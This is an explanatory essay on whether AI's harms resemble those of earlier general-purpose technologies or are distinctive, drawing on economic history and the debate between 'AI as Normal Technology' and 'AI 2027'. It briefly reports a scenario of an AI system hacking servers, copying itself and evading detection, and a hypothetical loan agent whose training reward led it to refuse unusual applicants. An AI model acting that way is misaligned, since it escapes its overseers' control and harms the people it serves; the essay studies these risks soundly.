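# Technology-generic and AI-specific framings of the harms of AI

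## What does it mean to call a harm of AI ordinary or distinctive?

People who think artificial intelligence (AI) does harm disagree about what kind of harm it does. Some compare AI with steam, electricity and the internet, which made societies richer but also put people out of work, created monopolies and caused accidents until they were adequately regulated. Others think that software which reasons, acts on its own and may eventually improve itself brings unprecedented dangers. Each group has adopted a framing, a choice of what to compare a problem with. The choice matters because people then look for the causes, harms and remedies they know from the comparison.

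Under the technology-generic framing, AI's harms are mainly those that any powerful, widely used technology brings. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call a technology normal, even a transformative one, if its effects unfold through institutions and people stay in control of it. Under the AI-specific framing, the most important harms come from features that no earlier technology had. Hardly anyone denies that AI can put people out of work in familiar ways, or that it has some unfamiliar properties, so the dispute is over which harms deserve the most worry.

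The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the most urgent arguments about AI policy to this disagreement. He treats some things as normal for a new technology, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, a dangerous early period like that of coal mining, and contests between attack and defence like that between locks and lockpicks. He contrasts these with the prospect of AI that improves itself, remarking that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets.

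### General-purpose technologies

The usual comparisons come from economics. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The National Science Board, which advises the US government, gives steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples in *General Purpose Technologies* (2018). The most common definition is that of the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a paper that they circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. It has three parts:

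- **General applicability:** a wide range of industries can use the technology as an input.
- **Technological dynamism:** its performance or efficiency keeps rising fast.
- **Innovational complementarities:** improvements in it make it worthwhile for the industries that use it to innovate too.

The last property creates a feedback loop. A better electric motor gives a factory owner a reason to redesign the factory. The new factory uses more electricity, and sales to the larger market pay for better motors. The loop can also work in reverse, with makers and users each holding back investment because the other does.

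Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, doubted that AI was a general-purpose technology. In their data, AI had many uses but was not widely used. A US Census Bureau survey found that 2.8 percent of firms were using or testing machine learning in 2017. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 percent of American job postings in the information sector, and less in every other sector. AI also had close substitutes, since a firm could usually go back to its older software. Vannuccini and Prytkova preferred to call AI a "large technical system", an infrastructure of chips, data, algorithms and companies that develop together.

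Those adoption figures predate ChatGPT and don't reflect current use. By 2025 a majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey were using AI, although Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) caution in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this total includes software that transcribes dictated notes. The point about infrastructure is less dated, but it gives little support to the AI-specific framing, because power grids are infrastructure too. Another observation by Vannuccini and Prytkova poses a greater problem for the comparison with electricity. A general-purpose technology normally encourages other people to invent, whereas AI takes part in the inventing by searching through possible combinations of existing knowledge.

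### Agents, alignment, superintelligence and self-improvement

Four terms recur whenever people argue that AI is a special case.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. For example, while a chatbot can describe the flights to Lisbon, an agent can compare the fares and buy the ticket. Its mistakes may therefore take effect before anyone has looked at them.

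*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a huge mathematical function with adjustable numbers, train it, and then test how it behaves. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can write down rules and train a system on them, but cannot check directly whether the system has absorbed them.

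*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The definition covers nearly every task because computers have long beaten people at narrow ones, such as arithmetic and chess (Wilks, 2019). Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which speeds up the next round. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much research progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. They expect diminishing returns and physical limits to slow the loop eventually. At a multiplier of 100, researchers would get through ten years of ordinary progress in about 36 days, then meet the same obstacles they would have met after ten years without AI.

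### From Wiener to the essays of 2025

The argument began long before such systems existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that Victorian machines had "involved only power", whereas the new ones did a certain amount of thinking, so old assumptions about human control no longer held. His evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* included a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected such machines to design their successors and called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Bostrom stated the AI-specific framing outright in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: superintelligence "would not be just another technological development". His 2014 book *Superintelligence*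 made the case at length. According to Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Bostrom argued there that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence and that governments should regulate its development heavily, perhaps restricting it to a few approved researchers. Wilks objected that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods. In April 2025, two rival essays appeared by coincidence within a fortnight of each other. On 3 April Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and has a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. On 15 April Narayanan and Kapoor published theirs, in which AI resembles electricity and its largest effects take decades.

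### Cause, size and remedy

Someone who calls a harm of AI distinctive may mean that it has a new cause, that it is larger or faster than earlier harms, or that it needs new remedies. A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the other two, but writers often treat them as if they must go together. This mistake appears, for instance, on a course page at Aalborg University, which tells students that Denmark can lean more on existing regulation if AI is "normal" and may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

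A harm can have a new cause and be ordinary in every other way. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, which developers call sycophancy, and Narayanan and Kapoor link this tendency to cases of "AI psychosis" that surprised most observers. The tendency comes from training, and cars and power stations had nothing like it. But the number of victims might turn out to be modest, and courts might handle their claims under ordinary product liability law.

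AI can also have very large effects without a new kind of cause. Narayanan and Kapoor say their expectations about jobs are at the aggressive end of the range among economists. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "normal" because of the scale of the change they expect. It interprets them as allowing for systems that could, within a few decades, replace people in much of what people do. The objection is fair as a point about English, but it doesn't undermine their thesis. They use "normal" to describe how a technology and a society affect each other, and a very large change can still pass through firms, courts and parliaments.

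Ordinary dangers have often needed new remedies. American coal mines and meatpacking plants were on Thompson's list because regulation reached them late. The same holds for AI. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not count against laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. Conversely, someone who fears an enormous harm may still propose familiar remedies. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the engineer Makrehchi (2025) likens the worst risks of AI to those of nuclear technology and proposes measures including independent audits, incident reporting and export controls. He adds that treaties may work too slowly for software that anyone can copy.

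Remedies usually work by interfering with a cause, so a new cause is a good reason to check whether the old remedies still work, though sometimes they will. The technology-generic and AI-specific framings are claims about what causes a harm. The size of the harm and how to remedy it have to be argued separately.

### Hope and alarm under each framing

Both people who fear AI and people who want it built have used the AI-specific framing. *AI 2027* presents an alarmed view, in which a fictional company finds that one of its systems could probably hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection. Good shared the AI-specific framing, but he opened his paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The dispute can look like one between optimists and pessimists because the loudest exchange is between people who compare AI with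 electricity and people who fear extinction.

The generic framing divides in the same way. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) presents AI as the latest in a series of innovation waves and expects it to bring great prosperity in the long run, after a difficult adjustment. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson describe the same history far more pessimistically in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, as a thousand-year struggle over who gains from technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the book when they predict that AI's downsides, including inequality, will resemble those of earlier technologies.

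| | Hopeful | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-generic** | Zeytoon-Nejad: AI is a new wave of innovation that can raise growth and welfare | Acemoglu and Johnson: a powerful few may take the gains, as they often have before |
| **AI-specific** | Good: humanity needs an ultraintelligent machine, and soon | Kokotajlo and colleagues: self-improving AI may escape human control |

These writers do not fit neatly into the grid. Zeytoon-Nejad also thinks that AI differs from most earlier waves because it takes over cognitive work. Good's hopes depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A preference about the future can also influence a judgement about causes. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people's wish that it were true.

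### One bank, two investigations

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI agent that reads applications, asks for missing documents, checks incomes, and approves or refuses loans. A year later, a newspaper discovers that the agent has refused thousands of people who would have repaid, most of them self-employed with incomes that rise and fall.

An investigator who uses the technology-generic framing starts with the bank. Its managers wanted to save on wages, bought a product in a hurry and kept nobody on who could hear an appeal. The agent had learned from twenty years of the bank's decisions, in which loan officers had also turned away the self-employed. Vannuccini and Prytkova warn of this fault, citing the programmers' motto "garbage in, garbage out". The investigator blames the managers, the vendor that oversold its product and a regulator that never asked for an audit. The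 recommended remedies are written reasons for every refusal, appeals to a human, outside audits, fines and compensation.

An investigator who uses the AI-specific framing starts with how the agent was trained. The developer had rewarded it for a low default rate. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot default, so the training favoured refusing anyone unusual, although nobody had chosen that rule or could have found it in the code. Wiener described the same problem in a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. This is a failure of alignment, and the fault lies mainly in the developer's training method. Bank staff who followed every procedure may have done nothing wrong. The investigator recommends tests on odd cases before release, research into what networks have learned, limits on what an agent may decide alone, and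 a quick way to switch it off.

A loan officer with a bonus for few defaults would also have turned away the self-employed, as a sceptic will point out, so much of this case is not new. But a manager could have questioned the officer, or read an old-fashioned scorecard line by line, and has no equally direct way to inspect a neural network. The bank could still test the two explanations by retraining the agent on corrected records and keeping the reward the same. If the wrongful refusals stopped, the old records were the main cause; if they continued, the reward would become the more likely cause. Neither result would show how large the harm could become. If thirty banks bought the same agent, all thirty could refuse a self-employed baker whichever explanation was right, and in either case an appeal to a human being might get the baker a loan.

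## What harm did earlier general-purpose technologies do?

People who compare AI with steam or electricity are claiming that earlier technologies did a few recognisable kinds of harm and that societies got through it. Thompson's list of normal disruptions includes monopolies such as Standard Oil and the telephone company AT&T, which governments had to step in against, and the contest between guns and armour, which ended in a new balance. He describes the effect on jobs as short-run pain and long-run growth, but in the best-documented case the pain lasted longer than a working life.

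New technology has not steadily raised unemployment over the long run. An IMF article (2025) points out that if each wave of technology over the past 200 years had done so, hardly anyone would still have a job. But an average over two centuries covers about eight generations, some of which did much worse than others.

### Wages in industrial Britain

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares what British workers produced with what they earned. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent, while the average real wage (adjusted for prices) rose by 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as their wages were starting to catch up.

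Allen also divided the growth of output per worker into the contribution of capital such as machinery and buildings, the contribution of land, and a remainder, which economists call total factor productivity and use as a rough measure of technical progress. From 1800 to 1830, capital contributed 0.13 percentage points a year, land −0.19 and total factor productivity 0.69, for total growth of 0.63 percent a year. Land's contribution was negative because more workers were sharing it. Technical progress therefore accounted for all the net growth in those three decades, and the average wage did not grow.

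| Growth per year | Output per worker | Technical progress | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.94% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.89% | 1.61% |

According to Allen's figures, the gains went to owners of capital. Their share of national income rose from 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent. Labour's share did not recover until around 1900.

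His explanation is that the new machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose. On this account, the rise in inequality was part of how the growth happened, because owners saved part of their profits and spent the savings on more mills and machines. If they saved half, for example, a rise in profits from 20 to 40 percent of national income would have doubled investment from 10 to 20 percent. Eventually the country had built up as much capital as the new technology needed, the profit rate levelled off, and wages began to follow productivity.

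Other historians blame bad luck. Harvests failed, the Napoleonic Wars made food more expensive, and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, kept prices high until 1846. Allen replied that his model reproduces both phases without these events, so perhaps they were incidental. The model shows that technology and saving could have produced the pause, but not that they did, because one country's history with one turning point can fit several explanations.

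Some economists doubt that there was a pause at all. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster than in Allen's data and output more slowly, which would mean that workers gained most. Allen considered Clark's figures no improvement on the existing ones. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because purchasing power depends on the prices of what workers buy, while labour's share depends on the prices of what they produce. If cloth gets cheaper and bread does not, a mill owner has to sell more and more cloth to pay a weaver a wage that buys hardly any more bread.

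The dispute is now part of the debate about AI. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls the story of stagnant wages contested at best and possibly "simply wrong". The story is contested, but Crafts's objection concerns who received the gains, and by his figures too, workers' living standards lagged behind what they produced. Only figures like Clark's would imply that the harm did not occur.

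In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson give politics a much larger role than Allen does. They argue that higher productivity raises wages only if employers use machines in ways that create useful work, and only if workers have enough power to claim a share. British workers had little power in the early nineteenth century. Parliament had outlawed trade unions, and few workers could vote. In August 1819 an estimated 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting with deadly force. This became known as the Peterloo Massacre. According to Knowable Magazine, the economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery after seeing what power looms did to the cotton trade, and added a chapter on it to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*.

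The dates only partly fit this account. Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824 and restricted child labour in textile mills in 1833, shortly before wages began to rise. But most urban working men could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal standing until 1871, by which time real wages had been growing for decades. Some of that growth would probably have happened without reform, through the build-up of capital that Allen describes. The effect of politics is easier to see in things a wage index leaves out, such as the length of the working day and the employment of young children in mills.

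### The telephone operators

A wage index also leaves out what happened to the individual workers who lost their jobs, and historians can rarely trace them. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) traced American telephone operators in *Answering the Call of Automation*. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. Its operators, almost all young white women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. This became more expensive as the network grew, because every new subscriber could call everyone already on it. AT&T therefore began to install mechanical switches, which let customers dial for themselves, and by 1940 these served more than half of the network.

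The switches reached similar cities at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, another mid-sized manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used such differences as a natural experiment to study what happened to the women already working as operators and to the girls who would otherwise have become operators after them. They collected the dates from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles, and focused on 2,846 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had changed over by 1940.

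To answer the first question, the researchers had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart. Many had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to trace them. They matched each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood, then compared cities that had changed over with cities that had not.

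The operators did badly. A decade later, those in cities with the new switches were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. At the time, the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. It reported in 1933 that, after a year, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, many of them after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

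The next generation did much better. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city changed over, but young women's overall employment rate did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, and some took worse-paid jobs, such as serving food. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They found less evidence of this in manufacturing cities and in places hit hard by the Great Depression, where job losses seem to have outweighed the new work.

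The study is strong evidence about a narrow case. Operators held only about 2 percent of young women's jobs, but turnover was so high that automation may have eliminated a potential first job for 10 to 15 percent of some age groups. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that AI could affect a far larger share of employment, but also point out that AT&T eliminated its operators more abruptly than most occupations now at risk are likely to disappear. The harm fell mainly on older operators and would not have been visible in local employment rates.

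### Exploding steamboats

Steam engines changed people's wages and also killed people when their boilers exploded. American riverboats used high-pressure boilers, which were light and powerful but sometimes burst. The historian John Burke describes these explosions in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). In an early disaster in 1816, a boiler burst on the steamboat *Washington* on the Ohio River. People disagreed for years about what caused such explosions, and some engineers suspected an explosive gas. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments, partly with federal money, and in 1836 it recommended rules for building and running boilers.

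Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after an explosion on the *Moselle* at Cincinnati killed well over a hundred people. The law required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and the explosions continued. A much stricter law in 1852 required federal inspectors to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure well above its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack during the test instead of bursting later with passengers aboard. The inspectors also licensed pilots and engineers, and deaths from explosions fell afterward.

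That was 36 years after the *Washington* and 16 years after Congress received the Franklin Institute's advice. The stricter law did not prevent the loss of the *Sultana* in 1865, when exploding boilers and the fire that followed killed more than a thousand people. It also did not cover factories. Massachusetts introduced binding construction rules for boilers used on land in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. By then, electric motors had begun to replace steam engines.

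### Standard Oil and AT&T

Standard Oil dominated American oil refining for about three decades. By around 1880 it refined about 90 percent of the country's oil, partly because railway companies, which ran an older technology, gave it secret discounts that smaller refiners could not get. Congress passed a general law against monopolies in 1890, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies.

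A monopoly can also come back, as AT&T's did. As Feigenbaum and Gross recount, patents protected the company and its predecessor, Bell Telephone, until 1894. When the patents expired, thousands of independent companies started up, many in rural areas Bell had ignored, and by the early 1900s AT&T served only about half of American telephones. It then bought up independents across the country, and by the early 1930s its share was back to 79 percent. In most cities it was the only telephone company, so an operator who lost her job to a switch could not take her skills to a rival exchange. The government did not break up AT&T until 1984.

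### Were earlier alarms false?

A common reply to worries about AI is that people have panicked about every new technology and have usually been wrong. ITIF's podcast episode *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) opens with "generations of fear mongers" who blamed society's troubles on everything from bicycles to email. Its guest, a psychologist who studies these panics, makes a rather different argument.

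*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes worried about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology appears and attention moves to that.

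One of her examples is radio. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics. Comic books came next, when the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency in 1954. His work helped bring about restrictive laws. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and music.

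Orben complains that research arrives too late to settle anything, so people drop one worry for the next without finding out whether the first was justified. These episodes do make the alarm over radio look silly, but her examples come almost entirely from media and children's leisure. A mistaken fear of radio serials doesn't imply that the fear of boilers was mistaken.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, gives a much grimmer list. The agency says that in all 14 of the first volume's case studies, authorities had received early warnings and failed to prevent the harm. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report on that volume, mentions hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos. The second volume added lead in petrol.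 American doctors publicly warned about it in 1925, but the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

A list of ignored warnings can't show how often warnings are right, so the editors of the first volume also invited industry representatives to submit cases where a government had taken precautions that proved unnecessary. They received no suitable examples. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, compiles 88 alleged false alarms from critics of regulation and interviews with experts, and checks each against scientific reviews. About a third turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Only four proved to be false alarms: a swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated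 food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

Four of the 88 cases, less than 5 percent, were false alarms, but that figure depends on a strict definition. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had acted on the alarm and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism does not count, because no government restricted the vaccine. Most people would still call it a harmful false alarm, since parents refused the vaccine and vaccination rates in Britain fell. Even if all the unsettled cases proved harmless, false alarms would make up less than two-fifths of the list, which was drawn largely from writers who were trying to find false alarms.

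The 1976 swine flu campaign shows that a precaution can be unnecessary and still have been a reasonable decision. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans, at a planned cost of $135 million. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came. But the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Leaving aside inflation and side effects, a vaccine that prevented losses on that scale would have been worth the money if the chance of an epidemic was above roughly 2 to 3.5 percent. The better criticism is that officials hardly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an outbreak.

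Fears about work were sometimes justified for one group of workers but not for another. In the 1920s and 1930s, people feared that openings for young workers had permanently disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that this fear was misplaced, but a 30-year-old telephone operator had good reason to fear for her own job.

Weapons are the hardest case for the view that a new balance emerges by itself. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about advanced AI. When a Canadian parliamentary committee asked him about past alarms, he agreed that many of the people who raised them were wrong, but added that nuclear weapons proved both real and catastrophic, and that governments treat them very differently from the internet (openparliament.ca). Guns eventually defeated armour, and armies adapted. No defence has caught up with nuclear missiles, and the balance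 that exists depends on treaties and the threat of retaliation.

### How much could anyone have changed?

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but slowly and in stages. If AI came to replace human labour in most fields, he thinks the closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Nobody directed either revolution, and a correct warning helps only if somebody can act on it. In an earlier talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel asked whether a comparison on that scale should affect what people do now, and argued for "measured skepticism".

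His doubt is serious, because an event can be enormously important and still leave people at the time with nothing useful to do about it. An English reformer in 1780 with a perfect forecast of the next century would have had no steamboats to inspect and very probably no seat in Parliament. Orben describes a related difficulty, which she takes from the technology theorist David Collingridge. Nobody knows what harm a new technology will do, and by the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. She concludes that policy on new technologies may always be something of a gamble.

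The steamboats suggest a more hopeful answer. Congress acted late, when the boats were already essential to trade on the Mississippi, and the rules still worked. Congress only had to understand why boilers burst and let inspectors fail them, which it could do without foreseeing the whole Industrial Revolution. Smaller choices were possible even earlier. For example, local managers at AT&T's regional companies decided when each city would get its switches, and could have given older operators longer to find other work.

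Writers who disagree about how much to fear AI agree that rules made a difference in the past. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* presents the record as overwhelmingly positive and opposes stringent regulation of AI, yet it credits evolving rules, better practices and refinements to the systems with keeping earlier technologies manageable. Brookings, another Washington think tank, calls the policy response "a crucial variable" in limiting the harm. Engineers could have built safer boilers before 1852, and some did, but passengers could not tell which boats had them, and better telephone switches did not weaken AT&T's monopoly.

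Jobs and wages are a partial exception, because investment and new demand for workers reversed much of the harm without any law. But this recovery mostly helped people who came later. A British weaver who started work in 1800 was old or dead by the time wages began to rise quickly, and the secretarial jobs created after automatic telephone switches arrived went largely to women younger than the operators who had lost their jobs. Helping those operators would have required something like unemployment insurance, which Congress established nationally in 1935, more than ten years after the switchboards closed in Lawrence.

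## What is the case for treating AI as a normal technology?

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, they mean that it is a tool today, and they predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future. They also recommend treating it as one, because they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Many of their critics agree that today's AI is a tool but reject the prediction that it will remain one.

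The most thorough criticism is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*. The group disputes six claims that it finds in the essay:

1. Advanced AI, once it exists, will spread slowly.
2. AI progress has strict speed limits.
3. Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
4. Controlling AI is enough, even without alignment.
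5. Policymakers can give "speculative" risks a lower priority.
6. Nobody needs to prepare yet for risks that are far off.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Scott Alexander's reply point by point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they explained that he had mostly talked past them and that they would probably end up talking past him. But most of their answers are in the essay and the guide.

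### From invention to everyday use

The argument starts from a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through society, which takes place in two steps: individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. Narayanan's slides on the essay give each stage its own example, measure and speed limit.

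| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

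Invention can be fast, but products take longer because mistakes in the real world can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. That took over two decades because it was unsafe to let cars that drove badly learn on public roads. Much of what people know about their jobs is also unwritten, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

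Diffusion is slower still. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired and trained workers. Since products improve through use, slow diffusion also slows innovation. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the economy would not transform suddenly even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit.

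Readers often mistake the normal technology thesis for a prediction that AI will stop improving. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and the authors responded in the guide that these new supporters might not have understood it. They predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so in their view neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. The fast progress since then therefore neither refutes nor confirms their thesis, which needs a test other than model releases. The essay offers one: they call the adoption of new applications a key metric and say they have seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

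The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the speed limits on AI should stay the same. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so nothing about driving itself requires the two decades that self-driving cars took. On this account, they took so long because their software learned less than a person does from each hour on the road, and future AI may learn more. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has already spent sixteen years watching how people and objects move, but it still shows that a limit on one generation of AI may not apply to the next. The argument is weaker against limits outside the software, because even an AI system that could learn all of medicine in an afternoon would have to wait for the results of a five-year drug trial.

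The same difference explains why the two sides disagree about how much recursive self-improvement matters. The AI Futures Project expects the loop to begin within two to ten years and calls it the key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that automation of AI research would increase gradually, without a single decisive moment. Their critics agree that it will be gradual but argue that gradual change can still be dangerous. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they barely discussed self-improvement because a system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. They also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it, but their argument does not depend on that judgement, which is now more than a year old.

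### Do cautious or aggressive adopters set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for slow diffusion comes from high-stakes decisions. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Newer systems have given people reasons for caution. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

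The AI Futures Project argues that this evidence concerns the most conservative adopters, whereas "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive." Hospitals may spend years considering a sepsis tool, but their doctors already ask ChatGPT about treatment plans without waiting for permission. In one study, 76 percent of doctors were using it for clinical decisions. The project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use each new model as soon as it works.

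Which adopters matter depends on the effect in question. A doctor who consults a chatbot may make better decisions that same day, but the hospital will not need fewer doctors or treat many more patients until it reorganises its work. Economy-wide productivity gains and most job losses require thousands of organisations to change, so they depend more on the typical adopter than on the boldest. But a single reckless adopter, such as a company that loses control of a dangerous system, can cause a disaster however cautious other organisations are.

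Competition can also push cautious adopters to take more risks. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such arms races as an old problem, citing earlier ones in industries including garment factories, meatpacking plants, mines and steamboats. Companies cut corners on safety when somebody else bears the cost, and stop when regulation makes them pay. Their main example from AI is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

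The cautious company led the self-driving car industry, where everyone could see who had caused a crash and regulators could take away a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media turned out differently. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, regulators have been slow, and TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on such algorithms. Aggressive adopters do well when harm is hard to trace back to them, and AI will have some uses where tracing it is hard and others where it is easy.

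Races between countries are harder to reconcile with this view. "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI accidents with accidents at nuclear power stations, which mostly hurt the country that allowed them, so governments have little reason to compete by relaxing safety. The essay excludes military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. The AI Futures Project appreciates the candour but objects that military competition is the main reason to expect a race. It adds that armed forces depend on civilian companies for their AI, so a government that fears falling behind may be reluctant to restrain those companies. The essay does not answer this objection, which is a serious omission.

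Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians, defends a narrower claim about how people take up AI. He draws on sociologists who describe the adoption of new tools as a social process of spreading information and learning. Hype encourages people to experiment, early adopters show what is possible, and most others wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to use. People stop using tools that disappoint them. Vinsel thinks AI has followed this pattern so far, to the point of being boring. He also says scholars now know that AI tools are useful for historical research.

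Vinsel's account explains why a historian may hear about an impressive tool and not use it for years. It cannot settle the dispute with the AI Futures Project, because a technology can spread in the usual way and still have unusual consequences. Vinsel also says he has quite limited interest in the ideas of Silicon Valley's elite and prefers to study organisations and everyday life. That is a reasonable choice for a scholar of adoption, but it leaves out the companies that the AI Futures Project worries about most.

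### Intelligence and power

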